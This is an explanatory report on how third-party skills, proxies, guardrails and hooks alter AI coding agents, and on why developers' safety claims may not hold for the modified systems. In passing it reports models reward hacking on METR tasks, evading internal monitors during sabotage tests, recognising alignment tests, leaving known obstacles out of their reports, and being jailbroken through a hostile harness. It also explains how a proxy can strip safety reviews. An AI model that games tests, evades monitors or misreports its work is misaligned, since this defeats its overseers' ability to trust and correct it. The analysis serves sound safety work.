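# Third-party add-ons to AI agents and the validity of developers' safety claims

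## What are aftermarket safety wrappers, and where do they act on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line and acting on the results. The model itself only produces text. A layer of ordinary software around it gathers and sends the material the model needs, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Engineers call this layer the harness, though many research papers call it the scaffold. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists prompts, tools, control logic, memory and retries among the layer's parts.

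A company that sells an agent usually supplies the model and harness together, along with safeguards such as filters, monitors and account checks. It tests some combination of these and publishes claims about how safe that combination is. Customers then add parts from other suppliers. Here, an add-on is any component that changes how the agent runs and comes from a party other than the model's developer. An aftermarket safety wrapper is an add-on sold or shared as a protection. Many add-ons unrelated to safety plug into the same few places in the software, so a tool for tracking costs can accidentally switch off a protection.

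Suppose a firm licenses a commercial coding agent. One of its programmers installs a skill for repairing software tests from a public marketplace. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of job. The IT department routes traffic between the agent and the model through a proxy, a relay that lets the department hold the access keys and watch spending in one place. The security team buys a guardrail, a filter that inspects each action the agent is about to take and can refuse it. Nobody has been reckless, but the running system now includes work by a skill author, a proxy maker and a guardrail vendor, none of whom took part in the developer's tests. The firm has become an integrator, the organisation that combines the parts and uses the result.

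### One request, step by step

Suppose the programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. The session takes four turns. In the first, the model has the tests run, and three fail. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and has the tests run again. In the fourth, it reports that all the tests pass. Every turn goes through the same cycle, called the agent loop. The detailed public documentation for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, shows what happens inside the loop.

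The harness starts by assembling the context, which is all the text the model will receive. The programmer's sentence is a small part of it. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex adds instructions for the model, a definition of every available tool, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command may access), the customer's standing instructions and a note on the working directory. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, with "system" highest, then "developer", then "user". OpenAI's server writes the system message, but software on the customer's machine supplies the tools and most of the instructions, so the customer's side controls much of what the model reads.

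According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model sees a short description of each skill when a session begins, and the full text loads only when the agent uses the skill. From then on, the skill author's instructions sit in the same context as the programmer's request. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillGuard* that a skill can therefore change how the model reasons before it calls any tool, and can then lead the agent to open files, run code or contact other machines. A plugin can bundle several parts, including skills and connections to outside tools, which mostly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to external services.

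Next the harness sends the context over the network to the model, at an address that can be configured. Codex can use any address that implements OpenAI's interface, and a firm can point Claude Code at a proxy in much the same way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which opens a second encrypted connection to the model provider. The proxy therefore has the whole exchange as readable text, including prompts, tool definitions, tool outputs, and any passwords or keys in them. It can record all of this, alter it, or send it to a different model.

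A proxy can also accidentally change how an agent works. Claude Code requests many of its optional features with a header (a label attached to the request) and a matching field in the body. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* warns that stripping the header but passing the field causes an error. If the proxy strips both, the feature turns off without an error.

The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run the test suite. The reply passes through the proxy on its way back. A malicious proxy could replace a tool call with another that looks equally valid, and Xie and colleagues point out that the agent cannot tell from the outside whether it received the provider's exact response.

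The next step is the permission check, where most safety wrappers act. Hooks run first. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set event, without a request from the model. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty such events, from the start of a session to a change of model. Safety wrappers mainly use the event just before a tool call, when the hook receives the proposed call and can deny it. If the hook returns no decision, the call must still pass the ordinary checks. Claude Code doesn't show the model that a hook ran unless the hook blocks something, in which case it shows the model the reason.

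The ordinary checks depend on the mode the customer has chosen. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command. For auto mode, now the usual starting point, Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists checks in a fixed order, with some exceptions at each stage. The customer's own rules come first and can allow an action, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask the user. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder then pass automatically. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that blocks actions that exceed the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to follow hostile text the agent has read. In the example, the first turn would pass immediately if a narrow rule allowed the firm's test command. Otherwise, the classifier would check it.

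The firm's guardrail could run at this step as a hook, or inside the proxy, where it would screen tool calls as they pass. Using a hook is more complicated because skills and plugins can bring their own hooks, and a skill's hooks stay active for the rest of the session once someone has invoked it. Some plugins can also approve actions, within limits. A programmer who installs a skill for its instructions may therefore also be installing something that acts at the permission step. Administrators can prevent this by restricting Claude Code to hooks they manage centrally.

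If nothing blocks the call, the harness executes it. Protections at this stage can cover less than a customer would guess. The Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers run outside it, and Bolin leaves them to enforce their own limits.

Finally, the harness adds the result to the context and calls the model again. When a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. What the agent does after a guardrail blocks a call therefore matters as much as the block itself. For this reason, after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, an interactive session in Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user.

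Instructions can also get lost in long sessions. When the context fills up, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which may omit a limit the user stated near the beginning ("don't push anything yet"). Anthropic tells customers who want a hard guarantee to write a deny rule, which the harness enforces on every call. An instruction in the context works only as long as it is still there and the model follows it. A skill that tells the agent to be careful has the same weaknesses, while a guardrail can stop the agent.

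The table sets out what each kind of add-on can reach.

| Add-on | Where it acts | What it can read | What it can add, alter or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Context, then actions through the agent's tools | Whatever its scripts can open | Adds instructions and scripts; may bring hooks |
| Plugin | Context, tools and events | Depends on what it bundles | Adds skills, tools and hooks; may approve or block calls |
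| Proxy | Between harness and model, in both directions | All traffic, as readable text | Can alter, drop or redirect any of it |
| Guardrail | On text, or on tool calls before they run | The text or call it receives | Blocks; some products also redact text |
| Hook | At set events inside the harness | The data for that event | Can change or block a tool call |

### What firms can buy or download

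Skills are plentiful. Pan and colleagues cite a count of more than 1.4 million available skills, and they drew their own sample of 1,260 from SkillsMP, a marketplace with 63 categories. The larger figure counts published skills and doesn't show how many are used. Catalogues like this tend to contain many items that few people use.

LiteLLM is a well-known proxy. Its guide *Use Claude Code with Non-Anthropic Models* gives the commands for running Anthropic's harness with models from Google and OpenAI, which shows that a harness can be used with other developers' models. Xie and colleagues repeat an earlier study's figure of tens of thousands of installations for the most widely deployed open-source template for such routers. That figure comes closer to measuring use, though a single installation might serve one hobbyist or a whole company.

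Anthropic has its own self-hosted gateway. Anthropic's *LLM gateway* states that the company does not endorse, maintain or audit third-party gateways, and does not support sending Claude Code's traffic to other companies' models. Anthropic has also warned customers against using two LiteLLM releases that were compromised with credential-stealing malware.

Guardrails are more varied. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several developers, offers guardrails that act on text and can block a model's reply while it is still arriving. Progent, a research tool that Pan and colleagues describe, puts a programmable layer of rules between the agent and its tools, which is the kind of screening the firm in the example has bought.

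### Safeguards on the server and safeguards in the application

The developer's own protections live in two places, and an add-on affects them differently depending on which.

Some safeguards run on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that check for violations of its usage policy in real time, alongside human review. Customers can't uninstall these classifiers because they don't run on the customer's machine, and swapping the harness should not affect them.

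Others are part of the application the customer runs: permission prompts, allow and deny rules, the sandbox, and the snapshots that let a user undo file edits. A firm that uses the model with another company's harness loses all of these and gets whatever the new harness offers. A firm can also keep the original harness but turn most of the checks off, for example by using Claude Code's bypass mode.

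In practice, where a check runs does not always determine who controls it. Claude Code originally made its own call to auto mode's classifier. Newer versions can have Anthropic's server do the review as part of the ordinary request to the model, but the application still has to request it. The customer can turn off that request with one setting, and a proxy can drop either the request for review or the answer.

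The result depends on how the proxy fails. If the review never takes place, Claude Code goes back to making its own classifier requests. If the proxy cuts the response short or garbles the verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. These are sensible defaults, and they mean that a badly built proxy will more often cause expense or frustration than reduce the firm's protection. Another harness may not have them. Claude Code may also deny a command that a guardrail hook has rewritten after the server's review, because no verdict covers the new version.

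Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second server-side protection, a probe that scans the tool results the agent reads for prompt injection (instructions planted in a file or web page to hijack the agent). When the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context. Anthropic presents the probe as one half of auto mode, so a firm that moves to another harness may not have it.

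An agent also loses the server's protections if a proxy sends its requests to another company's model. The customer has not removed those protections, but the requests no longer reach the original developer's servers.

### Claims about a model and claims about a system

This affects how to read a developer's safety claims. A model-level claim covers the model alone, for example that it refuses a certain class of request. A system-level claim covers the model together with its harness and safeguards. OpenAI argues that an agent's surrounding setup can change the measured result, and uses "configuration" to mean the exact system and conditions of a test, not just the model's name.

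Anthropic's auto mode is a good example of a system-level claim. Anthropic built it because users had stopped reading permission prompts and were accepting 93% of them. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The 17% figure is the one relevant to safety, but it rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The tests used Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, while Anthropic's current documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the usual default and says customers can choose another model. The published error rates therefore describe an older configuration, even without any third-party changes.

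Developers put such results in two kinds of document. A system card is a report on a model's evaluations that the developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic issues one with each new model family. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument holds only within the scope and under the assumptions it sets out.

OpenAI wants evaluation reports to identify the tested system by its model, reasoning setting, tool access, harness and safeguards. The firm's coding agent may have the same model and reasoning setting as the system the developer tested. But the skill has changed the agent's prompts and perhaps its tools, the guardrail has added a check that the developer never tested, and the proxy may not be passing everything through.

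## Which version of the system do developers test, and what do they claim about it?

Developers usually test more than one version of a system. They run some tests on the bare model, some with a filter or an age check in place, and some inside their own coding agents. One system card can include results from all of these. The firm has to know which version a safety claim describes before it can find out whether the claim still holds with the firm's skill, proxy and guardrail added.

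### One model, several sets of protections

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model sold under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields have to apply through a verification programme. A customer may therefore learn little about one from a cybersecurity result for the other.

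SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows the effects of such differences in more detail. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, tested several variants of OpenAI's flagship model, all built from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model). Some had the full production safeguards. One ran without the system-level classifiers, which are filters outside the model that screen for biological misuse. Another, which OpenAI has not released, also lacked the model's own biological safeguards.

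On a benchmark of requests for help in evading screening, every variant with production safeguards refused throughout the assessment. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI about this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. This all happened in about the three weeks before the model's release on 17 November.

A tester with access only to the production variants would have recorded the same perfect score before and after the fix. The classifiers were responsible for nearly all the refusals on that task, but the production result didn't show this. Ordinary customers can't switch off OpenAI's classifiers, so the weakness would have mattered mainly when a classifier missed something. Still, a customer who reads "the system refuses" can't tell which layer is refusing, and so can't tell what would happen if an add-on interfered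 with a layer.

### What the system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) uses different configurations for different tests. The table lists the main safety tests. The comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse.

| What OpenAI tested | Configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations based on real use | Model without system-level safeguards | As good as Sol or better |
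| Users under 18 | Under-18 protections in place | Better than Sol in all six categories |
| Jailbreaks | Main model without production safeguards | OpenAI's most robust frontier model to that date |
| Coding work | Simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks | About half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol |
| Prompt injection through third-party content | Automated attacks | Resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% |

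OpenAI leaves its system-level safeguards off in the first test because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard. It describes the jailbreak results as a measure of one layer only, and adds that classifiers in the product make jailbreaks much harder. The product OpenAI ships should therefore resist jailbreaks better than these scores suggest. For a firm that runs the model in its own harness, the scores are in one respect more useful than a score for the full product, because they don't depend on parts the firm may have replaced. But they come from prompts OpenAI chose, which differ from the text a model works from after loading a third-party skill.

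The failure rate for prompt injection fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold drop, but this is an average over single attacks. OpenAI uses a stricter measure for its multi-turn jailbreak tests, under which a model facing *n* attempts succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. If we apply that measure to prompt injection and treat each attack as independent, the chance of resisting 100 attacks in a row is 0.9979 to the power of 100, or about 81%, so an attacker has about a 19% chance of getting through at least once. This is only a rough guide because real attacks aren't independent, but an agent that reads hundreds of files and web pages a day gives an attacker many opportunities.

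The coding simulation comes closest to what the firm's programmers do, but it used the work of OpenAI's own staff and OpenAI's own harness, and the firm may have neither. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the card's account of its alignment tests, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This warning applies to a firm that has changed the harness, because the harness is part of the setting. Two weeks later OpenAI corrected the card's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs, which shows that even the developer can be wrong about which configuration it tested.

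The card describes a new protection that should still apply when Astra runs in other people's software. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour. This monitoring should cover the firm's modified agent if the agent still sends its requests to OpenAI. The monitoring has limits, though, since Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to do so during certain sabotage tasks.

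Model upgrades also make these results outdated quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came eleven weeks after the Astra card. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but OpenAI saw their resistance to jailbreaks slip and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. They were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This last finding matters particularly to a firm with a guardrail, because a blocked action is an obstacle the agent ought to report.

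Anthropic's cards include a comparison directly relevant to other companies' harnesses. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model on claude.ai, its chat site, with the same model on the API (the interface through which other software calls it) with no system prompt. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. Anthropic reported a similar benefit in its September card for Mythos 5.1. That model needed the instructions more, because it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

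Companies that build on the API do not automatically get claude.ai's instructions. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Anthropic advises these companies to add comparable safeguards themselves. NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in that advice, but the advice fits Anthropic's own results. It also means that Anthropic relies on these companies for part of the protection, while its published scores for claude.ai describe a product that already has it.

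Anthropic's prompt injection figures depend heavily on the setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports two results from the Opus 5 card. In Anthropic's own software, no attack on the browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, a security firm, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8. The 129 scenarios weren't a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of around 2%. A browser agent from another company would also be a different target.

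Anthropic's 2.0% and OpenAI's 0.21% aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's figure allows the attacker 15 attempts and OpenAI's is an average over single queries. Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat compared what the three companies disclosed for an earlier generation of models. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and reported improvements over its predecessors, but published no absolute success rates for different kinds of agent. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without showing how they changed over repeated attempts. An integrator needs a starting figure to judge whether its add-ons have made a system worse, and a relative improvement doesn't provide one.

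### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI argues that nobody can judge a test until they know what claim it was meant to support. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different harness.

| Claim | Suitable harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do this kind of task when the setup draws out its best | The strongest setup a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, effort, cost and time, and why the setup is a credible proxy |
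| Comparison: one system does better than another under shared conditions | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance | Shared tasks, tools, scoring and budget, with known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections are sufficient against a given attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by a defined adversary | Safeguards tested, method of attack, harness and effort allowed |

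The same test can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, uses a small set of standard harnesses so that its scores are comparable. When it moved to different testing software, it reported the change and ran the models again. These practices make its comparisons trustworthy. But a model might do better in a harness built for it, so METR's scores can understate what the model can do.

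OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. The model did better when the harness used compaction, which condenses a long session while keeping the material the task needs. A tester whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model. But compaction can also drop a limit the user set early on, so a feature that helps an agent finish its work may not help it stay within its instructions.

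Test results also depend on the budget of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, raised the budget in one of its cyber range evaluations from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes performance with that harness and budget, and should not be treated as an upper limit. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, since an attacker who can afford many attempts may not mind a low success rate.

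The developer alone can no longer define the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably use, because customers and hobbyists keep building new add-ons. An add-on that manages memory better, or retries failed steps more cleverly, might bring out an ability that the developer's test missed. A claim that a model *cannot* do something is therefore only as good as the best harness anyone has tried, whereas one good demonstration is enough to show that it *can*.

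OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, the harness its customers are likely to use, so that they don't rely entirely on a stripped-down interface. This sensible rule prevents some of the worst underestimates of what the models can do, but it doesn't cover a firm that runs an OpenAI model in someone else's harness or uses Codex with half a dozen plugins.

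Safeguard tests raise the same problem from the attacker's side. Experts at the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had provided. They then used Codex to build a custom harness, in effect a hostile add-on, that kept the pattern going from turn to turn. OpenAI argues that a test of simple prompts would have supported only a narrower claim, about resistance to simple prompts. It also warns that giving the attacker too large a budget exaggerates the danger.

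A test result can be misleading even when the harness is good. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the test without doing the intended work. With those successes removed, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A capability test run with safeguards on can also underestimate a model, because the model may refuse a hacking task that it is capable of completing.

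The playbook leaves out claims about misalignment, which matter a good deal for agents. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its instructions or its users' interests. In a footnote, OpenAI says it does not try to settle how outsiders should test for it. OpenAI adds that more work is needed on how harness choices affect such tests, because a harness that supports longer tasks may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that appear.

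One of OpenAI's examples suggests why this is hard. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to believe that high scores might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may not behave well otherwise. An add-on could affect the result simply by making a session look more or less like a test, although none of these results shows that this has happened.

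### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date, in every run they completed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). This result is easy to misread without its conditions. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's cyber team, describes the range as a company network whose security design had been reviewed, with no deliberately planted way in. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to get through a much weaker simulated network.

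Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be around 75%.

Three conditions limit what can be concluded from the test. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Disabling the safeguards was deliberate and a good choice for a capability test, since refusals would have hidden the ability the institute wanted to measure. The institute says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in the public product. The lack of defenders is a bigger gap between the test and a real attack, because five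 hours is a long time to go unnoticed. The head start is the hardest to allow for, because the success rate alone isn't enough to determine how much easier it made the task.

So the test is strong evidence for a capability claim but provides very little evidence about safeguards. It doesn't show that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would break into a company on request. But a customer also can't assume that its coding agent lacks the ability because the agent has never shown it. The model has the ability, and the customer is relying on the safeguards around the public version.

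### What the documents leave unsaid about add-ons

None of the safety scores above is paired with a score for the same agent after a customer has added another company's skill, proxy or guardrail. Developers do test some extensions. In the Astra card's "Chat Plugins" test, OpenAI connected its own plugin services to a chat and checked whether the model took harmful actions through them. OpenAI found that Astra recognised harm in these tasks better than Sol did. This is useful evidence about plugins in an environment OpenAI controls, but it doesn't cover a marketplace skill that adds its own scripts and hooks to a coding agent.

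OpenAI appears to accept that a new harness can warrant new documentation, at least for its own products. When it built "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, it added an appendix about them to the Astra card. A third party that builds an always-on agent on the same model can write a similar document, but the card does not cover that agent.

If a report identified the tested system as fully as OpenAI's playbook recommends, the firm could list every difference between that system and its own. But the playbook gives the firm no way to tell which differences matter. A tool for tracking costs and a tool that rewrites the agent's instructions would both count as changes to the configuration, and OpenAI offers no threshold at which a change makes an old result unusable.

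Developers cannot test every arrangement. Switching each of the firm's three add-ons on or off gives eight configurations, and model updates or new skills create more. A developer could still test a few common arrangements, such as its agent behind a typical proxy, and publish the difference from its standard score. It could also state which parts of the harness a customer must leave unchanged for a claim to hold.

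Developers' safety claims don't cover protective add-ons either. The firm's security team may believe, perhaps correctly, that its guardrail makes the agent safer than the one OpenAI or Anthropic tested. But a resistance score of 99.79% doesn't show whether the guardrail would catch any of the remaining 0.21% of attacks, or only those the model already resists.

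## When does a safety argument still hold after the system is changed?

A firm can list every way its coding agent differs from the one a developer tested and still not know which differences affect safety. Engineers in other industries face the same problem when someone modifies a chemical plant or a railway after its approval, and many of them use a safety case to address it. AI researchers have adopted this method, and the firm can use it to work out how a skill, a proxy and a guardrail affect the developer's claims.

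### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The examples in the table come from the paper's sketch of a safety case for a general-purpose model.

| Part | What the developer has to supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its setting and the conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff |
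| Objectives | The standard for "safe enough" | Less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Arguments | The reasoning that connects the evidence to the objectives | The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event |
| Evidence | The facts behind the argument | Capability tests, reports from outside attackers, forecasts of later improvements |

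The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Even good test results need an explanation of why they show that the system is safe enough in this setting. Buhl and colleagues think that developers' system cards already contain such arguments, though mostly implicit ones.

For add-ons, the most important part of a safety case is its scope. Buhl and colleagues want developers to specify the system in detail, including its safeguards, and to list which later changes the case already covers and which need an updated case. In their sketch, the developer allows for a year's worth of expected improvement from better harnesses and prompts, and must write a new case if actual improvement exceeds that allowance. An add-on that modestly improved the model would therefore fall within the scope, but one that produced a sudden jump in ability would fall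 outside it, even a few weeks after release.

This only works if somebody notices when the allowance has run out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI researchers for treating a safety case mainly as a justification for releasing a model. In aerospace and defence, engineers begin the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Buhl and colleagues do recommend updating the case after release, in response to events such as a new jailbreak or a significant enhancement. But a developer can't update its case for a skill it doesn't know a customer has installed.

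The customer may not notice either, because the coding agent will probably go on fixing tests whether or not the developer's claims still apply to it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure". It lists new tools, updated middleware, network changes and new kinds of user among the changes that call for reassessment. It recommends targeted retesting after minor changes and a renewed evaluation after changes to core behaviour, which is more realistic than repeating the whole evaluation after every change.

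Some changes are outside the firm's control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company that builds on someone else's model may receive a new version without notice, so it can't count on keeping the configuration it originally assessed. The firm with three add-ons has at least four suppliers that could change its system this way.

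### From the tested system to the changed one

Some notation helps to show what is missing. Let *c*₀ be the configuration that the developer tested:

*c*₀ = (model, harness, safeguards, tools, environment)

The environment includes the people who supervise the agent and the systems it can reach. Let R(*c*) be the risk of a particular harm when someone uses configuration *c*, let *r* be the highest acceptable risk, and let C be the scope. The developer's claim is then:

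R(*c*) ≤ *r* for every *c* in C

Developers test a few configurations at most, so they need an argument even to cover the rest of their own scope. Call the firm's modified agent *c*₁. The firm can rely on the claim if *c*₁ lies within C and the developer's argument is sound. Outside C, the claim gives no information about *c*₁, which might be more dangerous or safer than the original agent.

To use the old evidence, the firm has to show how much higher R could be in the new configuration. Suppose the developer's tests show that R(*c*₀) is no higher than *u*, and the firm can show that its changes add no more than *d*. Then R(*c*₁) ≤ *u* + *d*, and the modified agent meets the standard if *u* + *d* ≤ *r*. If the firm calls a change irrelevant, it is arguing that *d* is zero. Otherwise it has to argue that *d* is no more than *r* − *u*.

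In OpenAI's prompt injection testing of GPT-6 Astra, for example, attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time. A firm that could tolerate 0.5% would have 0.29 percentage points to spare. A skill that doubled the rate to 0.42% would keep the agent within that limit, but one that tripled it to 0.63% would not. The firm can't determine from OpenAI's result which of these skills it has installed.

The inequality looks more exact than the real situation. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a qualitative limit for overall risk because they don't think anyone can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. The inequality is still useful because it shows that a firm needs to supply *d* as well as *u*, and saying "the developer tested this model" supplies only *u*.

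Goemans and colleagues call an argument a substitution when it turns a claim about one thing into a claim about something similar. In their example, a model that fails a set of tests on finding software flaws is probably bad at finding flaws in real software, provided that the tests and conditions represent the real world. The developer has to support that assumption separately. A firm that moves from *c*₀ to *c*₁ is also making a substitution, which assumes that the two configurations are alike in every respect that affects the risk in question.

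How hard this is to support depends on the add-on and the claim. The firm could record what enters and leaves its proxy. If requests and replies pass through unchanged, and the requests go to the same model, the proxy should not affect a claim about how the model responds. It would still affect a claim about confidentiality, because the proxy can read everything. A skill that adds instructions is harder to assess, because someone reading it might spot an obvious problem but couldn't predict exactly how a model will react. The firm would have to test the agent with the skill installed, which means collecting new evidence about *c*₁ instead of reusing evidence about *c*₀.

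The firm also cannot bound each add-on's effect separately and add up the results. Suppose a skill loads several pages of instructions, and a proxy trims long requests to save money. Each might be harmless alone, but together they could make a request so long that the proxy cuts the limits the user set before the text reaches the model.

Each extra assumption also lowers confidence in the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the power of 7 is about 0.95. Suppose the firm accepts that 95% and is 90% sure that each of its three add-ons is harmless. Its overall confidence drops to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 69%, even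 though it is fairly sure about each add-on. This calculation treats the doubts as independent, and a second line of argument could raise the figure.

### Guarantees with conditions attached

The supplier of a component can't inspect every system that will contain it, but can promise that the component will behave in a certain way as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

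Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the formal version. A contract contains a set of assumptions A about the component's surroundings and a set of guarantees G about its behaviour. If M is everything the component can do, the component satisfies the contract when

M ⊆ G ∪ not-A

Everything the component does must meet the guarantee whenever the assumptions hold. The paper's example is an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about how much the agent may pay out, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within that limit.

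If the policy service sends the wrong limit, the agent could pay a customer far too much and still satisfy its contract. A failed assumption and a broken guarantee can cost the company the same amount, but they need different repairs. Retraining the agent wouldn't help if the policy service was at fault.

Developers' safety results depend on assumptions too, although developers rarely list them all. For instance, the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode are informative about a customer's agent only if the classifier sees the action the agent actually carries out. If a hook rewrites a command after the review, Claude Code may catch it, but many other assumptions have no such check.

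When a firm combines components, it needs to match each supplier's assumptions with something that another supplier guarantees or that the firm can ensure itself. For example, a guardrail vendor might promise to inspect every action that the harness passes to it, but this covers all of the agent's actions only if the harness passes them all. Suppliers can also rely on each other's safeguards. The guardrail vendor may assume that the model refuses most harmful requests, while the model's developer assumes that customers add their own checks. Even if both act reasonably, the combined system may be weaker than either expects.

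A mathematical proof still depends on assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a way to prove that an agent's actions stay within a contract, and discusses what such a proof doesn't cover. For instance, an agent may record a payment that is within budget, but the record doesn't establish that the service charged no additional fees. The paper therefore treats separately who takes responsibility for each remaining assumption and what happens if that assumption fails. The firm in the example has probably never discussed these questions with its skill author, its proxy maker or its guardrail vendor.

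### How add-ons affect three kinds of claim

Goemans and colleagues distinguish three reasons to think a system won't do a particular harmful thing. It may be incapable of doing it even without safeguards, its safeguards may prevent it, or it may be capable of doing it but reliably behave well. Buhl and colleagues add a fourth, that other AI systems have verified its safety, but there are no well-established methods for this yet.

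**Inability.** A developer might claim that its model can't break into a well-defended company network. That claim rests on results from the best harness anyone has tried, and an add-on can improve on that harness by accident. Suppose the firm installs a skill that divides long jobs into stages, keeps notes and retries whatever fails. The skill's author may only have wanted better software tests, but the same improvements could help with an intrusion. Goemans and colleagues want separate tests for a technically skilled attacker who builds an agent around the model, because that agent might achieve more than the attacker could by talking to the model directly.

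Taking things away from a system can't easily break an inability claim. If the firm's guardrail only blocks actions, it gives the agent no new abilities. The proxy doesn't add any either, unless it sends requests to a more capable model.

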